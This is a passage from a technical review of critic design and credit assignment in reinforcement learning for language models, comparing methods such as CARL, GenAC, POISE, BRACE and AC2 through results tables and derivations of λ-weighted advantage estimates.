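The 7B warm-up took about 420 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The tool-using rollouts used about 300 of these, fitting used 110, and sorting the questions used 12. The student's training took about 400 GPU-hours, so the warm-up roughly doubled the computation for a single run.

Kumar and colleagues compared the curated warm-up with no warm-up and with a warm-up that used the same number of updates on randomly drawn rollouts. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two articles.

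| Warm-up | Calibration error, 7B | HotpotQA, 7B | HotpotQA, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated | 0.043 | 47.9 | 40.4 |
| Random data | 0.137 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| None | 0.238 | 39.2 | 29.6 |

At 7B, the HotpotQA scores for random data and for no warm-up each come from a single run, while the curated score is an average of three. The 3B scores are all averages of three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.9, so the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance.

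In Kumar and colleagues' detailed figures, the critic's predictions are spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, and about half the attempts succeeded at every level of prediction. This contradicts their explanation that the error of 0.238 comes from a critic that predicts about 0.5 for every question. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would give intermediate steps no credit, whereas one with scattered predictions could give them random credit.

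Curating the warm-up data mattered much more than the details of how it was done. With the 3B model, Kumar and colleagues tried requiring three or five correct attempts instead of one, changing the share of easy questions, and leaving out the better search engine. The average score across five benchmarks stayed between 46.8 and 48.0, compared with 43.6 for random data and 39.8 for no warm-up. These tests don't show which part of the curation produces most of the gain.

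Qi and colleagues, by contrast, saw no benefit from warming up the critic in their study of 1,460 problems, which several differences from CARL could explain. Their run made about 1,050 attempts per problem, giving the critic time to recover from a poor start, while CARL's student made five attempts at each of 128,000 questions. CARL also relies entirely on the critic's estimates to assign credit to every segment except the last, and because the critic and student share a network, a bad critic can damage the student directly. Qi and colleagues did warm up the critic for 15 iterations in their larger experiments, so their small study is not a general argument against warm-up.

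### Keeping the critic current

A critic becomes outdated as the student learns because the success rate it estimates changes. Suppose the student's chance of success from some state rises from 0.70 to 0.85 while the critic still estimates 0.70. The average continuation from that state then receives a credit of 0.15 when it should receive zero.

The basic remedy is to keep fitting the critic to new rollouts. In CARL, the 7B critic's explained variance rose from 0.52 after warm-up to 0.79 after 500 steps of joint training. Many trainers also make the critic learn faster than the student. Qi and colleagues give it ten times the student's learning rate, and Hou and colleagues update it twice for each student update. When they updated it only once, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set.

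Faster updates can make the critic unstable. Hou and colleagues traced most of the instability to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and froze those layers in the critic. Without freezing, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 90.6%, but accuracy on BeyondAIME barely changed. Shan and colleagues use a critic that reads written instructions, and they include the student's recent average success rate in its prompt.

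Staleness is worse in asynchronous training, where some machines generate rollouts while others update the student. This avoids waiting for the slowest rollout, but the data may come from a student several versions old. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic fitted to such data learns the older student's values. The gap between the old and new values was largest near the start of a response, where the two versions have the most text left in which to differ.

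A trainer could correct for this by dividing the new student's probability of writing each token by the old student's, then multiplying these ratios along the rollout. But the product becomes useless over thousands of tokens. If a typical ratio is 0.999, the product after 10,000 tokens is about 0.00005, and the final reward almost disappears from the target. BRACE applies the ratios only to the next 100 tokens and uses the observed result for the rest. The correction is only partial because everything after those 100 tokens still reflects the older student.

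The correction improved the critic modestly. On a search task, the critic's average prediction differed from the current student's success rate by about 0.07, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for the other methods. The student improved more clearly, scoring 26.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, while ordinary PPO scored 20.6% and the best alternative scored 24.5%. The correction added only 1.5% to the time per training step.

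Training with BRACE still worked better with fresh rollouts. It reached a score of 0.39 when Zhao and colleagues let the data lag by up to 5 versions of the student, 0.35 with a limit of 10 versions, and about 0.30 with limits of 15 to 50.

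## Choosing the critic's form and what it may see

The usual critic is a copy of a language model with a different last layer. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. The critic's last layer instead turns the hidden state into a single number, the estimated value, so this design is called a scalar critic. One pass over a rollout gives an estimate at every token. Some researchers have made the critic far smaller to save memory, while others have built critics that need more compute but give better estimates.

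### A probe on the student's hidden states

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copy with a linear regression on numbers that the student already computes. The method, POISE, averages the student's hidden states over the last few tokens of the problem and, separately, over the last few tokens of the reasoning. The regression predicts the success rate from these averages and from measures of uncertainty in the student's next-token predictions. Fitting it takes so little compute that the trainer can refit it at every training step.

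The probe predicts one number for the whole problem, V(start), so every token in an attempt gets the same credit, as in GRPO. Its advantage is that it needs fewer attempts per problem. POISE makes two, while DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, makes eight in the same experiments. With N attempts in total and m per problem, the variance of the update is

W/N + mD/N,

where W measures the variation among attempts at one problem and D the variation among problems. Spreading the same attempts over more problems therefore reduces the noise, provided the baseline is equally good. On a mixture of six kinds of task, POISE outperformed DAPO with equal computation.

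Choi and colleagues also found that the probe was competitive with a critic as large as the student, and often more accurate, in mathematics, programming, tool use and instruction following. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it had data from a finished attempt and the critic did not. Still, the result suggests that a student's hidden states contain usable information about how hard a problem is for that student. The comparison did not test the harder task of judging a single step.

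### A critic that reasons in text

The critic in GenAC, the method of Shan and colleagues, keeps the ordinary output layer and writes text. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, and the student's size and recent average success rate. The critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the trainer converts to a value between 0 and 1.

The argument for this design comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A scalar critic passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 36, however hard the problem is. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but only 36 stages can build on one another. Some problems seem to need more successive stages as they get larger. Evaluating a large logic circuit, for example, requires computing the earlier gates before the later gates that depend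 on them.

In 2024 Guhao Feng and Han Zhong constructed tasks in which computing a state's value is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which most computer scientists believe is smaller than P. If it is, adding parameters without adding layers will not let a scalar critic represent those values. A critic that writes text avoids this limit because each token it writes adds another pass through the layers, and each pass can use the tokens already written.

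This argument shows that hard cases exist, but not that judging a half-finished algebra problem is one of them. The theorem also concerns value under the best possible policy, whereas a critic estimates value under the current policy and needs only a good approximation. Getting around the limit requires reasoning whose length can grow with the problem, but GenAC's critic stops at 1,024 tokens, a gap that Shan and colleagues acknowledge.

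If the argument is right, larger scalar critics should be little better than small ones. Shan and colleagues tested this in their ten-seed experiment, using a frozen student, Qwen3-8B-Base, and critics of both kinds with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The test set contained 14,190 prefixes from attempts at 1,024 problems, and they measured the student's success rate from each prefix with 16 continuations.

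The scalar critics had about the same average error at every size. The generative critics' error was lower at every size, fell steadily as they grew, and varied much less with the seed. The gap was moderate. On familiar problems, one generative critic had a mean squared error of 0.053, compared with 0.067 for one scalar critic. Sampling noise in the measured success rates accounts for at most 0.016 of each figure.

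These results fit the complexity argument but don't establish it, because the two kinds of critic differ in more than reasoning. A scalar critic starts with an untrained output layer, while a generative critic keeps the original one. The generative critic's prompt also includes facts about the student. Those facts explain only part of its advantage, since removing them raised its error from 0.051 to 0.058 in a separate test.

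### How GenAC trains its critic, and what it gains

The critic first learns to imitate. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote reasoning and an estimate for one partial solution to each of 12,800 problems, and the critic trained on these texts. In the second stage, the student stays frozen and the critic trains by reinforcement learning on real outcomes. For an estimate v and a final reward R, the critic receives

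1 − (R − v)²,

or 0 if its answer contains no readable number. As with squared error, the average is highest when v equals V(s). In the third stage, the critic and the student train together, with updates to both on each batch.

The critic's mean squared error was 0.299 before training, 0.137 after imitation (about as inaccurate as GPT-5's estimates) and 0.051 after the second stage. When Shan and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the critic's reasoning was longer at first and fluctuated in length, but its final error was 0.056, so most of the accuracy evidently came from training on outcomes. This ablation compared only the critics, so it does not show whether a student would learn equally well from the critic that skipped imitation.

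GenAC uses about 2.1 times as much compute per iteration as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO, mainly because the critic generates about 300 tokens for every segment of roughly 120 tokens from the student. Shan and colleagues calculate that scoring 5 points in a long response instead of 33 would reduce the compute to 2.1 times GRPO's, but they did not train a student that way.

After 200 steps, the GenAC student averaged 51.90% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.39% for VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained scalar critic, and 50.22% for GRPO. The evidence that GenAC produces a better student is weaker than the evidence that it produces a better critic. GenAC was run only once. Two more runs of VC-PPO scored 51.23% and 50.93%, so GenAC leads the best VC-PPO run by 0.67 points, less than the 0.84-point gap between VC-PPO's best and worst runs. Nearly all of GenAC's lead over the first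 VC-PPO run came from two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where it was about 4 points ahead on each. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods were within 0.7 points of each other. The comparison also gave each method the same number of steps, although a GenAC step uses twice as much compute.

The generative critic ranked possible next steps and judged unfamiliar kinds of problems better than the scalar critic did, which is further evidence that its estimates are better.

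### A rival explanation of why scalar critics fail

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) argues that the problem is a poor fit between how credit is assigned and the student's architecture. A student's next token may depend heavily on a line it wrote thousands of tokens earlier. Its attention layers give some indication of which earlier tokens mattered, but the usual credit formulas don't use this information.

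Shi and colleagues' method, CompPO, makes two changes. First, a gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the later value passes back across each token. The gate is higher when the student's attention concentrates on fewer earlier tokens. Second, the critic is a small network that reads the student's hidden states from several layers and uses the student's attention to select information from earlier in the attempt. It adds less than 0.5% to the student's parameter count. They tested both changes separately on a 4-billion-parameter student, with five seeds for each combination.

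| Gate | Critic | Explained variance | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 0.61 | Standard | −0.15 | 52.6% |
| Based on attention | Standard | −0.08 | 55.2% |
| Fixed at 0.61 | Matched to the student | 0.45 | 56.4% |
| Based on attention | Matched to the student | 0.52 | 61.4% |

Negative explained variance means the predictions were worse than a constant. GRPO reached 53.8% in the same study. The matched critic writes no reasoning, yet it predicted its targets far better than the standard critic did. This seems to count against the view that a critic must reason in text.

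However, CompPO's critic does not estimate the chance of success. With the gate fixed at 0.61, each token multiplies all later value by 0.61, so 20 tokens before the end, the final reward contributes only about 0.005% of its size. Responses could run to 16,000 tokens, so for most of a response the critic's targets depend on its own nearby estimates and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. Explained variance against such targets can be high even when the critic is poor, as Qi and colleagues found with bootstrapped targets. The experiment shows that this critic suits this credit formula, but that does not weaken the complexity argument. Shi and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the standard critic they tested.

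### Why extra information can leave training unbiased

A trainer can also help a critic by giving it privileged information, meaning facts hidden from the student. This is possible because the student works without the critic once training ends. Venkatraman and colleagues trace the idea to robotics, where in 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues gave a critic the full state of a simulator while training controllers that worked from images.

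At λ = 1, the credit for a token is R − b, where R is the final reward and b is the critic's estimate before the student writes the token. The policy gradient is the average direction in which such credits push the student's weights. It is unbiased if that average points toward higher expected reward. Subtracting b contributes nothing to the average, because

Σ π(a | s) · b · ∇log π(a | s) = b · ∇Σ π(a | s) = b · ∇1 = 0.

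Here π(a | s) is the probability that the student writes token a in state s, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the student's weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has a gradient of zero. We can move b outside the sum only if b is the same for every token a.

In the earlier problem with approaches A and B, an accurate baseline of 0.40 gave average credits of +0.30 and −0.30. If the critic wrongly estimates 0.90, the credits become −0.20 and −0.80, but the gap between them is still 0.60. Only the gap matters on average, because making one choice more likely makes the other less likely, so the bad estimate adds noise but no bias.

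If the critic's input reveals which approach the student is about to choose, an accurate critic would estimate that approach's own success rate, 0.70 before A and 0.10 before B. The average credit would be zero for both, so the student would learn nothing about which is better.

The critic can therefore safely see a reference answer, because it exists before the attempt begins. It can also see other attempts at the same problem and their rewards, because the student makes those attempts independently. It must not see the rest of the attempt it is scoring, that attempt's reward, or any tool output or checker's feedback that arrives later. The trainer should also record the critic's estimates before fitting it to the same attempts, since it might otherwise memorize their results.

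POISE follows this rule by computing each attempt's baseline from the other attempt's hidden states. GRPO breaks it because the group average includes the attempt's own reward. Venkatraman and colleagues show that this only multiplies the credit by (K − 1)/K for a group of K attempts, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. GenAC's published procedure also breaks the rule slightly, by adding the current batch's rewards to the average success rate before the critic receives it. The effect is probably negligible, since one attempt should barely change an average over many.

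The guarantee is weaker when λ is below 1, because errors in the critic's estimates can then bias the credit.

### What the extra information adds

In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the critic's difficulty as a lack of information and prove that extra context cannot raise the lowest error a critic could achieve. For a fixed student, though, other attempts cannot reduce the error that comes from luck, because they are independent of how the current attempt will end. A reference answer can't either, because the problem already determines the answer. Such information must therefore help by making the value easier to compute or by showing the critic how the current student performs. A solution gives the critic the result of a computation it might not be able to do in one pass.

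*Le Critique*, by Venkatraman and colleagues from the French company Mistral AI, tested critics that could read information hidden from the student. In the Sudoku experiment, the student filled in one cell at a time, and the critic read the completed grid. Without the grid, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle to know whether a move is compatible with the solution. The extra information helped most on this task. Giving critics the answers to a mixture of generated reasoning puzzles helped less. In a third task, the student predicted the inputs or outputs of programs, and the critic read three other attempts with their rewards. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than GRPO on that task, but the critic that read the other attempts beat both.

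The privileged critic gave the best results in every setting and used the same amount of computation as the ordinary critic. But the students had only 4 billion parameters, each result is an average over two or three seeds, and the curves show reward during training, so they can't be used to tell whether a student is overfitting.

Qi and colleagues also tracked a held-out benchmark, AIME 2025, and found signs of overfitting. In their study of 1,460 problems, a critic that read the reference answer made the training reward rise faster. The student's AIME score also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then declined. An unbiased gradient does not prevent such overfitting, because it points toward higher reward on the training problems. The test used λ = 0.99 for the student's credit, a setting that led to overfitting even when the critic did not see the answer.

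On about 40,300 problems, showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning and improved the AIME score. Showing it official solutions, which were available for about 7,300 of the problems, brought a modest gain. In another experiment, a model graded open-ended responses against a rubric written for each prompt. Giving the critic that rubric improved its predictions but not the student's reward.

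Liang and colleagues found that the type of information the critic sees matters. Their student makes eight attempts at each problem. When the critic scores one attempt, it also sees a successful one and a failed one from the other seven, each labeled. If all seven succeeded, it sees two successes. If all seven failed, it sees two failures and the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with λ = 1 throughout.

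| Extra information for the critic | 4B student | 8B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| Correct answer only | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Attempts with the same result | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| Success and failure, without labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Success and failure, with labels | 50.3% | 51.6% |

DAPO, the best of the other methods, reached 46.2% and 49.3%. Most of the gain depended on having both successful and failed attempts, labeled as such. A worked attempt may help more than an answer alone because the critic can compare it with the student's partial reasoning long before the student reaches an answer.

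Reading the labeled attempts also made up for a critic's smaller size. With the 4-billion-parameter student, a 0.6-billion-parameter critic that read them had an explained variance of 0.655, while a 4-billion-parameter critic without them reached 0.446. The student trained with the small critic scored 47.8%, still above DAPO. In this experiment, a scalar critic's input mattered more than its size, and adding to that input takes less compute than improving the estimates by having the critic write out its reasoning. However, the method requires several attempts at every problem, so it loses one of the main savings a critic can offer.

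*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces AC2, which uses a reference solution written by the student. The student writes mathematical proofs, and a model judge scores each finished proof from 0 to 7. Once a proof scores at least 6, the trainer can show it to the critic during later attempts at that problem. The critic shares the student's weights and answers a written prompt with a value from 0 to 1, without writing any reasoning first.

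Wen and colleagues had the critic score about 1,500 prefixes at each of four points in training, with and without the reference proof. Its error was lower with the proof at all four points. They did not report a training run without reference proofs, so the effect on the student is unknown. The unbiasedness argument also doesn't cover much of AC2's training, because the critic's estimate replaces the final reward (λ = 0) on problems where the critic has proved accurate enough. If the critic undervalued a valid approach because it differed from the reference, that error would directly distort the student's credit.

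### Whether such a critic still learns from outcomes alone

A critic that reads a reference solution still needs no step labels, because its training targets are the final rewards of the student's own attempts. The reference is an input, and the critic has to learn from those rewards how a partial attempt's resemblance to it affects the chance of success.

A critic trained only on outcome rewards may still use other information. A reference answer usually takes no extra work to provide, because the checker already needs it. Other attempts and the student's own successful proofs come from the same training process. An official solution, however, requires an expert to write out the steps. A trainer who relies on official solutions therefore still needs expert labor, though much less than for step annotation, because experts write one solution per problem instead of labeling every step of every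 attempt.

GenAC's critic reads no reference solution, but its imitation stage departs further from outcome-only training. In that stage, the critic learns to copy another model's estimates, which are a form of model annotation. The critic's error differs only slightly without this stage, which suggests that a trainer could leave it out.

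## Turning value estimates into credit for each step

In most of the earlier examples, a step's credit was the change in value across it. A trainer can also use the final reward minus the value before the step. Most methods blend the two, with the parameter λ controlling the weighting.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the standard blend its name while training simulated robots to walk. Suppose an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and then ends with reward R. The change in value at each step is

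δₖ = V(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ) before the last step, and δ_N = R − V(s_N) at the last step.

The credit for step k adds up this change and all later ones, with each later change counting for less:

Aₖ = δₖ + λδₖ₊₁ + λ²δₖ₊₂ + … + λᴺ⁻ᵏδ_N.

At λ = 0, only the first term remains, so the credit is V(next) − V(now). At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the credit is R − V(now), so the critic serves only as a baseline. The full formula also discounts later rewards, but language model trainers usually omit this discount.

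At λ = 1, a poor critic adds noise but no bias, though each step's credit also includes luck from everything that happened afterward. A lower λ biases the credit only if the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because more data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias.

A small λ can correct a critic's error while adding little noise. In the earlier case where the critic badly underrates approach A but rates B correctly, choosing A gets a credit of −0.35 at λ = 0, while choosing B, the worse approach, gets −0.30. The work after A gains 0.65 on average, and λ passes part of that gain back to the choice, raising its credit to −0.35 + 0.65λ. With λ = 0.1, the credit for A is −0.285, which is higher than B's, and the noise of the final result enters at a tenth of its full size.

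### Why λ = 1 gives every step the same sign

Suppose the reward R is 0 or 1 and the critic's values lie between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, each step receives credit R − V(sₖ). If the attempt succeeds, this is 1 − V(sₖ), which cannot be negative, and if it fails, it is −V(sₖ), which cannot be positive. Kumar and colleagues use this argument to show that two steps in the same attempt can receive different amounts of credit but never credit of opposite signs.

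In the failed tangent problem, the values were 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the sound opening and 0.1 after the mistake. At λ = 1, the opening gets a credit of −0.3, the mistake −0.6 and the rest −0.1. The mistake gets the largest penalty, but the student also becomes less likely to repeat the sound opening.

The restriction applies to single attempts, not to averages. In the A/B problem with an accurate critic, choosing A gets +0.60 in the 35 attempts that succeed and −0.40 in the 15 that fail. The average is +0.30, the same as at λ = 0. A student trained at λ = 1 can therefore learn that A is better, but it needs more attempts.

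At λ = 1, a step's credit is the attempt's final score minus the critic's value estimate, so steps in the same attempt can get credits of opposite sign when the score is partial. For example, if an attempt scores 0.5 and passes through states valued at 0.3 and 0.7, the credits are +0.2 and −0.2. With rewards of 0 and 1, relying on the outcome penalizes good steps in failed attempts and rewards bad steps in successful ones. Relying on the critic's estimates instead avoids this, but any errors in those estimates carry over into the credit.

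### Splitting a tool call into query, extraction and answer

CARL, the method for training models to use tools selectively, shows how a low λ works in practice. Kumar and colleagues divide each attempt into three kinds of segment:

- **Query:** The student reasons and writes code that runs a search or a calculation. The segment ends when the code does, and the system then runs the code and adds the output.
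- **Extraction:** The student reads the output and writes a short summary. The system deletes the raw output and keeps the summary.
- **Answer:** The student writes its final answer.

An attempt with K tool calls has 2K + 1 segments, and every token in a segment gets the same credit. Deleting the raw output makes bad extractions easier to detect, because the student can no longer look up a fact the summary omitted, so its chance of success falls.

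In one failed attempt that Kumar and colleagues examined, the student had to find out when a film's director was born. The search returned a passage with the director's name and birth year, which raised the critic's estimate by 0.28. The student's summary kept the name but dropped the year, which lowered the estimate by 0.22. Assuming the estimate was 0.40 before the search, it rose to 0.68 and then fell to 0.46. With these values, the credits at different settings of λ are as follows.

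| λ | Search | Extraction | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.28 | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| 0.1 | +0.25 | −0.27 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.68 | −0.46 |

The good search gets negative credit once λ exceeds about 0.58. If the student had happened to remember the year and answered correctly, the faulty extraction would have received a credit of +0.32 at λ = 1.

### How λ and the boundaries affected CARL's results

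Kumar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with five values of λ and kept everything else the same, including the segments and the critic's warm-up. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MuSiQue contains questions that require combining two to four facts.

| λ | GSM8K | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of five benchmarks |
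| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87.2 | 40.4 | 21.1 | 48.0 |
| 0.1 | 87.1 | 40.7 | 21.3 | 48.1 |
| 0.2 | 87.0 | 40.1 | 20.6 | 47.7 |
| 0.5 | 87.0 | 36.5 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 31.2 | 12.8 | 40.9 |

The differences among the three lowest λ settings are too small to matter, but the drop at 0.5 and 1 is far larger than the variation between runs. As expected, changing λ made little difference on GSM8K. The trained student rarely uses a tool on those problems, and an attempt without tools is a single segment whose credit is R − V(start) at every λ. The relative drop from λ = 0 to λ = 1 was largest on MuSiQue (about 39%), where attempts have the most segments.

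A 7-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern on HotpotQA, scoring 47.9 at λ = 0, 45.4 at 0.5, 43.2 at 0.95 and 42.5 at 1, though each score came from a single run.

The benefit of a low λ depends on a good critic. Without critic warm-up, the 3B student averaged 39.8 at λ = 0, slightly below the 40.9 it averaged at λ = 1 with a warmed-up critic.

The position of the boundaries mattered almost as much as λ. Moving them from tool events to line breaks lowered the average from 48.0 to 43.6, and moving them to random tokens lowered it to 42.2. Both are above the 40.9 for tool boundaries with λ = 1, so crude segments with separate credit did better than sensible segments that all depended on the final result. Combining each query and its extraction into one segment lowered the average to 46.0. The drop was only 0.1 points on GSM8K but 3.4 on MuSiQue, where a good search is more often one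 of several dependent steps.

### CARL compared with Search-R1

Search-R1 is an open-source method for training language models to use a search engine, with a single reward for the final answer. Kumar and colleagues used it to train models on the same questions as CARL, with both GRPO and PPO, and gave the PPO version the same critic warm-up as CARL. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks that require searching.

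| Method | 3B student | 7B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 25.8 | 31.5 |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 24.8 | 35.5 |
| CARL | 35.4 | 42.2 |

With the 7B student, CARL's largest lead over PPO was on MuSiQue (30.4 against 22.1), even though neither method used MuSiQue questions for training. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, CARL averaged 31.9, against 23.6 for the better version of Search-R1.

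Kumar and colleagues warn that these comparisons "do not isolate the effect of credit assignment from other design differences." CARL's students call tools through Python code and work from summaries, while Search-R1 leaves the full search results in the text. In an appendix, however, they say that a drop in wrong answers relative to Search-R1, from 24% to 9% on one set of questions, isolates the contribution of segment credit. It doesn't, because the same design differences affect that comparison too.

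In a separate experiment that provides better evidence, Kumar and colleagues kept CARL's interface and summaries but assigned credit token by token with λ = 0.95, as Search-R1 does with PPO. The 3B student then averaged 25.1 on the search benchmarks, almost the same as Search-R1's 24.8. The interface and summaries therefore seem to add little without CARL's way of assigning credit. That method may still need them, because they create the segments. No experiment removed only the summaries. The critic also had to score different positions in the token-by-token version, which may have made it less accurate.

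### AC2 and unfinished attempts

CARL still needs the final reward to credit the last segment, so the student has to finish every attempt. AC2, the method that Wen and colleagues developed at Stanford, lets the student learn from continuations that it never finishes. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes one full attempt at each of 192 new problems. The trainer adds these to a store of up to 256 attempts.
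2. The trainer draws 192 attempts from the store and cuts each one at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens, which can be zero. It keeps only the part before the cut.
3. The student writes 16 continuations from each cut. If the critic has been accurate enough on that problem, most continuations stop after 10,000 tokens. Otherwise they run to the end and receive a final reward.
4. The critic estimates the value at the end of each unfinished continuation.
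5. The trainer credits each continuation with its value or reward minus the average of the 16. It updates the student on the new tokens only, and trains the critic to predict the average from the text before the cut.

AC2 computes the credit for an unfinished continuation with the λ = 0 formula, but replaces V(now) with the average value of the 16 endpoints. When the continuations run to the end, the same calculation gives the λ = 1 formula. In effect, AC2 uses λ = 1 on a problem until the critic has proved accurate on it, then switches to λ = 0.

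After the switch, the critic's targets are mostly its own estimates, so errors could build up. AC2 limits this by still running the continuations to the end on a quarter of the trusted problems. Without these checks, the student's best score was 18.66%, compared with 20.57% for the full method.

The method can rely on the critic for a problem only after checking it against real results on that problem, so it has to return to the same problems several times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic when a trainer has enough data to use each problem only once.

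### AC2's results

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on the 60 proof problems in IMO-ProofBench. The best average score was 20.57% with AC2 and 18.50% with GRPO. AC2 passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less decoding compute, which is the compute used to generate the student's text.

AC2 passed that score in 90 training steps, while GRPO took 120 to reach it, and each AC2 step used a little over half as much decoding compute. Much of this reduction came from shorter continuations, but AC2 also generated fewer responses per step (3,264 compared with 4,096). A version of GRPO that restarted from stored attempts but finished every continuation needed far more compute than AC2, so restarting alone does not explain the gain.

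The 2.5-fold figure leaves out the compute used for the critic, grading proofs, rereading stored text and updating the model, so the total saving could be different. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best of 16 proofs for each problem, AC2 still used compute more efficiently than GRPO, but the two methods levelled off at roughly the same score. This suggests AC2 made the student more consistent without improving the best proofs it could write.

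DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that judged proofs and supplied the final rewards, had no reference solution or marking scheme during training. AC2 avoids labeling individual steps but still depends on this model's judgment, and its critic learns to predict the grade the model will give a proof.

### Why short chunks are harder to score

With chunks of 2,000 tokens, AC2 was still close to the main version after 50 steps, scoring 16.03% to the main version's 16.41%. Its score then peaked at 16.62% and fell to 13.57% by step 120. Wen and colleagues suggest that a critic can judge longer chunks more accurately.

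A simple calculation supports this. If the critic were exact, the λ = 0 credits within an attempt would be uncorrelated, so their variances would add up to the variance of the final reward. For rewards of 0 and 1 that total is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success at the start. Cutting the attempt into more segments divides the same total among them. If N segments matter equally, the typical size of each credit is

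√(p(1 − p)/N).

With p = 0.5, the typical change in value per segment is 0.22 for 5 segments, 0.10 for 25 segments and 0.005 for 10,000 single tokens. AC2 allows attempts of up to 50,000 tokens, so chunks of 10,000 and 2,000 tokens give at most 5 and 25 segments. The critic's errors don't necessarily shrink along with these changes. AC2's critic also gives its estimates in steps of 0.1, so rounding alone could hide many of the changes across a 2,000-token chunk.

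The experiment is not a clean test of chunk length, because Wen and colleagues also reduced the spacing between possible cuts to 2,000 tokens.

### Was AC2 the first to use λ = 0?

CARL, which appeared in May 2026, used λ = 0 by default in this kind of language model training. AC2 appeared about four months later, and Wen and colleagues mistakenly write that, to their knowledge, it is the first method to do so.

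They also write that any λ above 0 requires the final reward. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an earlier method that avoids waiting for it. The student writes long responses in windows of up to 8,000 tokens, and the trainer updates it after each window, even if the response is unfinished. The credit formula stops adding changes in value at the end of the window. With λ = 0.95, changes more than about 100 tokens later barely count, so stopping early affects only tokens near the cut. The method reduced training time by 60% and reached 62% on AIME 2024.

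The ByteDance student continues unfinished responses in later training steps, and the critic learns only from finished ones. CARL also finishes its attempts. Unlike both, AC2 saves compute by abandoning many continuations after the critic has scored them.

### Adapting λ to the length of the response

When each token is a separate step, the student's credit has the same problem as the critic's bootstrapped targets: with a fixed λ below 1, the final reward hardly reaches the early tokens of a long response. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, proposed making λ depend on the response's length L:

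λ = 1 − 1/(αL),

where α is a constant that the trainer chooses. In the credit for the first token, the final reward then has a weight of at least about e^(−1/α), however long the response is, as Wei and colleagues point out.

The table compares several settings for a 10,000-token response. The reach, 1/(1 − λ), is roughly the number of later tokens whose changes in value still count. *Limite 1B*, a 2026 technical report on a small language model, uses a related rule, λ = 0.5^(1/L).

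| Setting | λ | Reach in tokens | Weight of the final reward for the first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 0.95 | 20 | Effectively 0 |
| Fixed | 0.99 | 100 | Effectively 0 |
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.000000002 |
| BPCO, α = 0.4 | 0.99975 | 4,000 | 0.08 |
| *Limite 1B* | 0.99993 | 14,400 | 0.5 |

With VAPO's setting, the first token still gets practically no credit directly from the final reward. The rule helps by extending the reach to 5% of the response, so a token's credit reflects whole passages instead of the next few words. Removing the rule lowered VAPO's score on AIME 2024 from 60 to 45. But the rule isn't essential in every method. The ByteDance method with truncated responses reached 62 on the same test, from the same base model, with λ fixed at 0.95.

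Qi and colleagues compared ways of setting λ in their study of 1,460 problems. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 learned faster than λ = 1 and overfitted less than a fixed λ of 0.99, so they adopted it for BPCO.

### The case against normalizing credit

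Many PPO programs normalize the credits in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Qi and colleagues argue against both operations.

Dividing the credits by their standard deviation keeps the updates large when they should be getting smaller. Suppose the student has nearly mastered its training problems and the remaining credits, mostly critic errors, have a standard deviation of 0.02. Normalizing multiplies them by 50, so the student keeps changing in response to noise.

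Subtracting the mean can reverse a credit's sign. If the average credit in a batch is +0.10, a step with a credit of +0.04 ends up at −0.06, and the student becomes less likely to repeat a step that helped. At λ = 1, the subtraction can also give steps in the same attempt opposite signs, but only because of how other attempts in the batch turned out.

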